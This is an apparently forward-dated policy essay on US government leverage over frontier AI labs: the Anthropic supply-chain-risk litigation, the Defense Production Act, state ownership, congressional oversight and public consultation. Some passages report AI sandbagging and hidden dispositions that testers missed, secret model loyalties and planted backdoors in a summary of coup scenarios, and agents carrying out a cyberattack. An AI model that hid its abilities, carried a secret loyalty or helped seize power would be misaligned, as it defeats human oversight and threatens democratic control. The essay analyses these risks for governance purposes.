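In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

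Hegseth argued partly on democratic grounds, saying that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide what the military does, rather than "unelected tech executives". Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would treat Claude as dangerous to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat Claude as essential.

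Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military. A lab's refusal does less harm to the government when a rival is ready to sell, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

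The formal designation followed under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in different courts under each. The dates below come from the California order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, except the last, which comes from *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
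|---|---|
| March 3–4 | Hegseth signs the designations and notifies Anthropic |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to pause the other designation |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
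| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| November 18 | The government urges the court to refuse |

The law in Lin's case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic didn't fit this description and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the administration. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after the public announcements. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Anthropic in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

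The Washington case concerns a 2018 law on federal supply chains, which covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that building restrictions into a model through training counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. He also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's advocacy.

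The two courts also understood the technical risk differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the department has it, and that the two limits existed only in the contract. Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might train into a model, and wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both can be right, because Anthropic can't change a delivered model but could train its replacement to behave differently. The department tests replacements, though the sandbagging experiment described earlier suggests that testers can miss a hidden limit. The same would be true of any lab's model, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

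Katsas's reading gives the government a lot of power over suppliers. National Law Review points out that it could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being legally classed as a national security threat.

By late November, Lin had struck down the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. The department could still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear Anthropic's case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

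Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those exclusions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, so either he was exaggerating or the parties also disagreed about how far those limits extended.

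Normally, a lab that turns down a government's terms loses the contract. Lin made this point in March, writing that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the contract's annual value. Anthropic could afford the fight. It raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A lab that got half its revenue from defence would probably have accepted the terms.

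### What Memorandum 11 asks

While both cases were pending, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the June 5 directive on getting the most advanced models to security agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within the law. The service says the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA must also work with industry to protect data centres and advanced AI technology. This could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical help.

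On this account, the memorandum instructs agencies, but participation is voluntary for companies. A lab that accepted the help would be better defended against foreign spies, and officials would learn how well it protects its weights. After February, though, a lab might wonder what consequences refusing would have, beyond losing the help.

Either side of the Anthropic dispute can use the words "steerable" and "controllable" to support its position. A commander may think a model is controllable only if it carries out every lawful order, while an engineer may think a model that is too unreliable for a weapon isn't controllable.

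### Computing, data, land and power

Governments also own things that labs want. The strength of their bargaining position depends on whether the lab can get the same thing elsewhere.

Public computing gives a government little power over frontier labs, because the labs have far more computing of their own. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, the whole machine would take about a year and a half to train a single model to California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024, even gets some of the computing time and tools it gives academics from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

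Such machines are more useful for learning about AI. Researchers can use them to retrain an open model or test new ways to detect a model that hides its abilities, without needing a lab's permission. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. The group's proposal is due by January 1, 2027.

Government data is harder to replace. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that combines federal supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The labs get hard scientific problems and expert partners, and the government sees how their models perform on those problems. The order that created the programme calls for rules on intellectual property, cybersecurity and the vetting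 of outside partners. These rules protect the government's data but don't require a lab to test its models for dangerous abilities or report how it uses them internally.

Research ties can also end because of an unrelated dispute. After Trump's February announcement, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the same department, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its own teams to pause work that used the company's models.

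Land and electricity may give governments the most leverage over labs, since a lab can order chips from a supplier but a new power connection can take years. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for large AI data centres. Developers had to meet security standards and evaluate the national security implications of models developed there. Trump replaced the order that July with one that offered federal land without the evaluation requirement. A lab could have avoided Biden's conditions by building on private land, but one in a hurry might have accepted them.

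### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew every few years. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to perform it before its other work. The government pays for what it gets. An order rated "DO" goes ahead of ordinary orders, and one rated "DX" goes ahead of both. The Act protects the company from claims for damages if obeying makes it late for other customers. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, and its managers can be jailed for up to a year.

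Priority orders were designed for goods such as chips. If the government placed a rated order for AI chips, the supplier would have to fill it before a lab's order for the same chips. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a DX rating for AI as part of a national project to reach human-level AI.

The Act also lets the government demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Biden's reporting rule relied on this power. Trump's rescission of the rule left the power in place, so a later president could try to restore the reports without a new AI law. Critics of Biden's rule said Congress had intended the power for studies of industrial capacity, and no court ruled on that objection before the rule was rescinded. Officials normally have to keep business information they collect this way confidential, so the public might learn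 very little.

Whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to comply depends on what Hegseth would have demanded.

- **The same model, sooner.** This is the ordinary use of the Act, and Anthropic would have had little ground to refuse.
- **The same model, without the two limits.** Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could have answered that the rule is about payment and delivery, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to escape a priority order by rewriting its terms.
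- **A retrained model.** The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could also have argued that forcing it to write a different model violates the First Amendment. The government's best reply is that the Act covers anyone the president finds "capable" of doing the work.

In 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators, which it had never sold. But GM was already preparing to build them with a medical company, so nobody learned whether the government could have forced an unwilling manufacturer to start making a product it had never made.

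Lin's findings imply that the second demand would have been enough for most purposes, because no technical safeguard enforced the two limits. But if Anthropic was right that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets, no order could have changed that.

### Stakes, special shares and nationalisation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected the companies to join a national project more or less voluntarily, working with the government much as Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon, and their researchers to move to secure sites.

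By December 2026 the government had a Super Intelligence Force, voluntary testing and a signed accord, but the labs were still privately owned, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. The date he predicted has not passed yet. His prediction covers only one of several forms of ownership, which differ a lot in what they give the government.

| Form | What the government gives | What it can ask for | What it learns | How the lab can refuse |
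|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Money | Votes in proportion to its shares, and perhaps a board seat | What other shareholders learn, unless it negotiates more | Raise the money elsewhere |
| Special voting share | Approval of a merger, or a rescue | A veto over listed decisions | That the company plans one of those decisions | Give up the merger or rescue |
| Joint project | Money, sites, computing and secret information | A say over goals, security and use | Most of what the project's staff know | Stay out, though its researchers may leave to join |
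| Nationalisation | Compensation | Anything an owner can order | Whatever managers and records can reveal | Sue, while staff can resign |

A minority stake can give a government almost no influence. In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It took no board seat and no special right to information, and promised to vote with the company's directors on most matters. A similar share of Anthropic would cost far more. Press figures for the company's value in the week of its listing ranged from $1.27 trillion to almost $2 trillion, so 10% would cost between $127 billion and almost $200 billion, many times what it would cost to hire every AI evaluator in the world.

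Some governments have bought stakes in frontier AI labs, but the best-known examples aren't democracies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic.

A special voting share, or golden share, is cheaper and more precise. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a share that lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Steel dropped a plan that September to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company the government would use its veto. A golden share in a lab could let the government veto moving model weights abroad or releasing a model before outside tests. But the Illinois case was about jobs, and a president could also use a share in a lab for purposes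 unrelated to security or testing.

Outright nationalisation of a US lab would almost certainly require an act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes. The lab's researchers could still leave, and without them the model weights the government acquired might be out of date within a year.

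The main arguments for a joint project are that a state can protect model weights from foreign spies better than a start-up can, and that labs working together would not have to race each other. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that merging the labs would reduce competition between them, but think it might intensify the race with China. They worry more that a single project would concentrate power, since no rival could offer an alternative or expose misconduct. They conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds that a huge secret project would be hard to hide and might lead China to sabotage it.

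### The Manhattan Project's contractors

Supporters of a national AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Private companies did much of that work in government-owned plants. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. People had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, so it accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs. It also gave up any patents and asked the government to cover its liability.

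The government paid for and owned everything, but it still depended on the contractor's judgement. The physicists' design for the first large reactor needed about 1,500 fuel tubes. DuPont's engineers insisted on room for 2,004 as a precaution. When the reactor started up in September 1944, a by-product of the reaction unexpectedly shut it down, and the extra tubes supplied the power to overcome the problem. An army officer reading DuPont's plans would have had trouble telling whether the extra tubes were necessary or wasteful.

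Public ownership also did not ensure that the public, or even most of Congress, knew what the government was doing. In 1943 Truman, then a senator who investigated military waste, agreed to stop asking about Hanford. The project cost about $2 billion, but only a few leaders in Congress learned what it was for before the United States used the bombs. The war explains much of this secrecy, but some of it continued after the war. In 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a military experiment, and people living nearby did not find out until 1986.

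In one respect, DuPont was easier for the government to control than a frontier lab would be. DuPont had no bomb business to protect, and the government was its only customer for plutonium. Frontier labs have investors and millions of other customers, so they have more reason and more ability to resist government control.

### Do closer ties give the public more control?

An elected government that buys from a lab or owns part of it has more ways to influence it, but its demands depend on which officials make them. In the Anthropic dispute, the department wanted to remove two safeguards, one of which protected Americans from surveillance by their own government. The department's defenders can fairly say that Congress should write such limits rather than a company. Until Congress does, terms that permit "all lawful uses" let the executive branch do anything that older laws don't forbid.

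A government that needs a lab's product is also a less reliable judge of it. In April, the US government was defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk while discussing how to use the company's Mythos model, and news reports said the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. During the suspension in June, federal agencies were among the first to regain access.

Governments that are owners have a similar conflict of interest. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission owned America's nuclear weapons plants, and it later promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics said it neglected safety to protect the industry it was building. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors later found the weak flood defences at Fort Calhoun.

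The United States hasn't made that separation in its AI policy. The NSA uses frontier models, and its director decides which ones qualify for government review before release. The public knows what the Pentagon asked of Anthropic mainly because the talks failed and the company sued. If Anthropic had signed in February, the two limits might have disappeared from a contract that few people outside the department would have read. The public may learn more after the new Congress meets in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will examine how the department's relationships with labs have influenced what it buys, as well as companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom.

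## How legislatures and the public check the executive

Most of the routes described so far bring information to the executive branch. The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market shows how little of that information may reach legislatures and the public, who are supposed to check the executive.

| Who | What they learned about the evidence | Why they didn't learn more |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Amazon's account of the flaw, plus whatever its own testing centre found | It apparently thought it had enough |
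| Congress | An official's testimony that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks | Four members asked for the technical evaluations, but individual members can't compel an answer |
| Courts | A customer's complaint | The customer dropped the case when access returned |
| Public | Anthropic's description of the Amazon report, and officials' remarks | Commerce publishes neither such letters nor the centre's recent assessments |

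Secrecy usually has some legal basis. Testing agreements bind officials to confidentiality, and the White House used exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold its testing framework. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but only after someone with a right to sue files a case, and the government can ask the court to exclude state secrets altogether.

The 2018 export law gives Congress a stronger right to information than those four members could use. Commerce must give its export records to a committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chairman or senior minority member asks. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. A committee could probably get much of the Fable 5 file the same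 way.

### How AI could help a leader escape these checks

An uninformed Congress is a familiar problem. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a less familiar one in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally, or keeps it after losing an election, needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and civil servants have to carry out orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.
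2. AI systems may eventually do much of this work, including surveillance, administration, hacking and some fighting. A leader would then need fewer people, and fewer people could stop the leader by refusing.
3. AI systems could be more obedient than the people they replace. A head of government could openly order systems that answer to the leader personally instead of to the law. Someone who builds the systems could also give them a secret loyalty that testers don't find.
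4. A small group might have exclusive access to the most capable models. It could use them to plan, persuade, design weapons and break into rivals' systems before anyone else had comparable help.
5. The group could then take power suddenly, or do it slowly by watching opponents and replacing independent officials. Legislators and judges might not recognise the slow version until they could no longer reverse it.

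The group could come from a lab, the government or both. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that if a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment were the first to control a far superhuman AI, liberal democracy would depend on a few people's goodwill and competence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways to take over an automated military, including backdoors and instructions that insiders have planted.

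No one has staged such a coup, so the argument rests partly on history and partly on forecasts. The first step seems well supported. The third is also plausible, since the sandbagging experiment showed that testers can miss a hidden disposition. The fourth does not hold in 2026, when several competing labs sell models of similar ability and armies still depend on people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably adds that concentrated access alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues offer an explanation, but it depends on AI replacing a large share of the people whose refusal could stop a coup.

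They propose three kinds of safeguard. Labs and governments should adopt rules against using AI for a coup and build them into the models, so that a military system refuses a plainly illegal order. Outsiders should audit models for secret loyalties, and security should be good enough that no single person, including the lab's chief executive, can get a version of a model without safeguards. Finally, several independent groups should have access to powerful AI and know what it can do. For a government, this means buying from more than one lab and telling the bodies that check the executive what its AI systems can do.

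The first safeguard, training military models to refuse certain orders, already has a legal problem in the United States. After the D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic, a lab that did this could risk the same designation, unless Congress required the refusal. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" doesn't cover illegal orders, but someone still has to decide whether an order is legal, and the department would want its own lawyers to do it.

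### Secrecy, and the power of companies

Some information has to stay secret, including test questions. An intelligence service may also lose a source if it explains how it knows that someone is trying to steal a model. These reasons justify keeping details from the public, but not from a legislative committee that regularly handles secrets. Legislators mostly need to know what the tests found and what officials did about it, and they can learn both without receiving the model.

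Checking the executive can also conflict with preventing misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might reduce terrorism but make it easier for governments and companies to abuse their power. Giving more elected officials access to test results involves much less of this trade-off than giving more people access to the models themselves.

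Another objection to limiting the executive is that it leaves power with the companies, whose leaders nobody elected. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a lab could use its internal systems to gain abilities normally associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without democratic checks. This is a good reason to keep the government informed, but it doesn't justify letting the president and a few agencies know things that Congress doesn't, because a better-informed Congress can restrain both the labs and the president.

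### What Congress can demand

The mildest tool is a letter, which a company can answer however it likes. A hearing puts questions and answers on the record, but witnesses can be vague, and each member usually has only about five minutes to question them.

Congressional committee chairs can often issue subpoenas, which are compulsory, alone or with their committee's approval, so a party that wins a majority gains much of this power at once. If the recipient refuses, the full chamber can hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, or a court can order them to comply. But the Justice Department has generally declined to prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's instructions, and the statute that lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court excludes officials acting for the government. Congress can therefore force answers from a lab more easily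 than from the agency that tested the lab's model.

Enforcing a congressional subpoena can be slow, even against a company. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising website. The Senate voted 96 to 0 the following March to seek enforcement in court, and a judge ordered him to comply in August. The subcommittee published its findings in January 2017, fifteen months after the subpoena. At the 2026 pace of releases, an AI lab would release several new models in that time.

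Classified briefings are faster, but members can't repeat what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, learned in a secret briefing that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't evaluate the programme because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. The New York Times revealed the programme to the public more than two years later. A senator who hears that a model can take over a power grid would have similar trouble judging the claim without a technical adviser.

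Congress can avoid some of these problems by writing the duty to inform into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of both chambers "fully and currently informed". A similar law for AI could require a public report on each government test within, say, 90 days, with a classified annex for committees. Congress can also withhold money until it receives the report. The defence act for 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until Congress received unedited video of military strikes on boats.

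### What Congress did in 2026

Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack mainly with letters. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, partly because the company hadn't noticed the attack as it happened. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), another group of members complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. In a follow-up, they said OpenAI had replied by pointing them to a conference presentation, a blog post, the METR and Redwood research, and technical reports, all of which were publicly available online.

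Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened the most serious inquiry on September 9. In a letter to Sam Altman, he asked 16 questions and requested documents by October 1. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Hawley objected that the outside investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. He also said OpenAI had redacted important details about that model. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

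Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30 with Chris Painter, METR's president. Painter said agents now work so fast, and in such numbers, that companies often rely on other AI systems to supervise them. He asked labs and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards. Hawley wanted developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Neither Hawley nor OpenAI seems to have published any answers to the 16 questions.

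California's Attorney General went further than Congress, which had mostly sent letters, by issuing a subpoena. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, was also leading 15 states that wanted information from OpenAI. States can keep an inquiry going when Congress loses interest, though OpenAI's dispute with California shows that a subpoena doesn't guarantee full answers.

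In June, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give Commerce's testing centre a statutory basis and authorise $100 million a year for it through 2029, ten times its reported budget. The draft would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government and stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

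In mid-September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. The House was about to recess until after the midterm elections. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson sent members home a day early.

### From January 2027

After their midterm victory, Democrats will control both chambers from January. They would struggle to pass laws over Trump's opposition, but they don't need his agreement to hold hearings or issue subpoenas. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when the Senate changes hands, so the next chair will decide whether to pursue his questions and how forcefully.

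WilmerHale expects committees to ask how CAISI's mission has changed, which models it is testing, and whether changes in its leadership and staff have reduced its independence. The firm also expects them to examine how labs test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Since the administration has stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, a committee could learn a lot by asking for them.

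Democrats haven't agreed on who should do this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report. Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Senate leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a public position. A single committee could build up expertise and save officials from answering the same questions repeatedly. The old joint committee on atomic energy did both, but critics thought it became too favorable to the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Several committees would be less efficient, but a lab or an agency would find it harder to win them all over.

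The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started on November 19, may help lawmakers gain expertise. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members. With the co-chairs included, eight of the 29 are Republicans.

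The caucus plans to bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members after a serious incident, endorse or draft bills, and give members outside the relevant committees a way to take part, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). A caucus is voluntary and can't subpoena anyone, so a lab that doesn't want to explain an incident can decline the invitation unless a committee chair is ready to follow up.

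### The Super Intelligence Force

The executive plans to oversee the labs through the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Scott Bessent.

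The White House didn't release a detailed charter. According to press accounts, the Force will study risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. It will also consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Its report is due after 120 days, about four weeks into the new Congress, and should cover civil liberties and the costs of too much regulation along with the risks.

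The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but no known provision of its charter requires it to publish its report or send it to Congress. Federal law requires many advisory committees that include outsiders to meet in public. But the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2005 that outsiders count only if they have a vote or a veto, so including Sacks and Rice may not trigger the requirement.

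Its visible work so far consists mostly of Clayton's statements. In October he said the government had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its agents patch their systems, MeriTalk reports. He also wants AI companies to take responsibility for what their products do. The Justice Department has set up a separate task force as the Force's main contact in the department. When this task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. National Law Review (2026) finds no separate approval requirement but suggests the process could slow investigations and give companies another official to appeal to. A criminal contempt case against a lab that defied Congress might go through the same process.

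Trahan complains that the Force has no congressionally authorised strategy that will last. Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Without authorisation from Congress, the Force can coordinate powers its members already have, but it can't create a reporting duty for labs, and the next president could quickly dissolve it. A temporary group can still be useful if its report leads to a law. The membership is harder to defend, because it includes the officials who run the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, both of which want the most capable models, but nobody whose job is to check those officials.

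### Asking the public

Consultation is the most common way for citizens to affect technical rules between elections. US agencies normally have to publish draft regulations, accept comments and respond to the important ones. The process tends to favour companies, because they can pay people to write long comments. The European Commission involved nearly 1,000 participants in drafting its Code of Practice, but campaign groups still complained that the large developers had better access to the drafters. The US framework for testing frontier models had no public consultation.

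A citizens' assembly chooses ordinary people at random, gives them information and time to talk, and asks what they recommend. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held one about AI-generated scam advertisements. It texted 200,000 people and chose 447 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met by video in groups of about ten, and most favoured verifying advertisers and making platforms liable for losses from fraudulent advertisements. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar duties. The government already wanted to act against scams, so it is hard to say how much of the law came from the assembly.

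Labs have tried something similar. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted on each other's statements and could add their own, which produced 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It shared about half its ideas with the list Anthropic was using. A model trained on the public version did as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less social bias. Anthropic didn't adopt the public constitution, but later used one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3.

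Taiwan's citizens may have helped to change a law, while Anthropic's participants changed one line of a company document that Anthropic was free to leave unchanged. Neither group discussed who should see a lab's test results or when the state may withdraw a model. A citizens' assembly could consider these questions because they are largely about values. For example, members could hear from a lab, an intelligence official and a civil liberties lawyer, then recommend how long test results may stay secret. The legislature would need to promise members that it will vote on the recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so.

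### What polls can tell a legislator

An NBC exit poll in November found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Lau and colleagues say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, so someone angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI. According to WilmerHale, candidates campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, so few voters were probably thinking about quarterly summaries to a state office.

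In an older survey with a clearer question, Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Support may have grown since the Hugging Face attack, but respondents didn't have to live with the effects of a delay or specify which rules they meant. A poll can show legislators that voters want them to act, but not whether a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is sensible or whether the power to stop a model belongs with Commerce, a new regulator or a court.

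### Capture by companies and by politicians

Elected officials who lack technical knowledge may rely on the industry for it. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that on CNN in September, Speaker Johnson called Congress "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people developing the technology and said any effort had to be a partnership with the companies. He is right that Congress has less expertise, but Congress is partly to blame. In 1995 it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff explained technical subjects to members.

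Companies can also press officials directly. According to the New York Times, Commerce agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. The sequence doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced the decision. That may be why House Democrats opened an inquiry into Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's decisions and Nvidia holdings associated with his family.

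Politicians who control a regulator's technical staff can also capture it, even if it is well protected from industry. The White House's halt to CAISSI's publications did not obviously benefit any particular lab, but it let political officials decide which findings the public could see.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, studied leniency by comparing how federal and state examiners rated the same American banks, which they examined in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The states' leniency seemed to come from concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. The study found no support for the common suspicion that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. For AI, this suggests that a second tester with an adequate budget, answering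 to a different authority, may help more than a long ban on testers joining labs, which would also make scarce experts harder to hire.

Integrity rules alone are weak protection against politicians. In September 2019 Trump wrongly said that a hurricane threatened Alabama, and local forecasters corrected him. The leaders of their agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, then criticised them in an unsigned statement. An inquiry found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated its scientific integrity policy. He wasn't punished, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him as its permanent head.

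Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president can dismiss the single head of a powerful agency at will, so the protection might not survive a lawsuit. A legal deadline for publishing results would be more reliable, because a new director would have to meet it too. Congress could also have the Government Accountability Office repeat a sample of the centre's tests. The GAO's head serves for 15 years, and the president can't fire him. The GAO has already shown that it can test released products without anyone's permission, but to test a model before release it would need a law giving it the same access as the executive.

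## Democracies that rely on another country's labs

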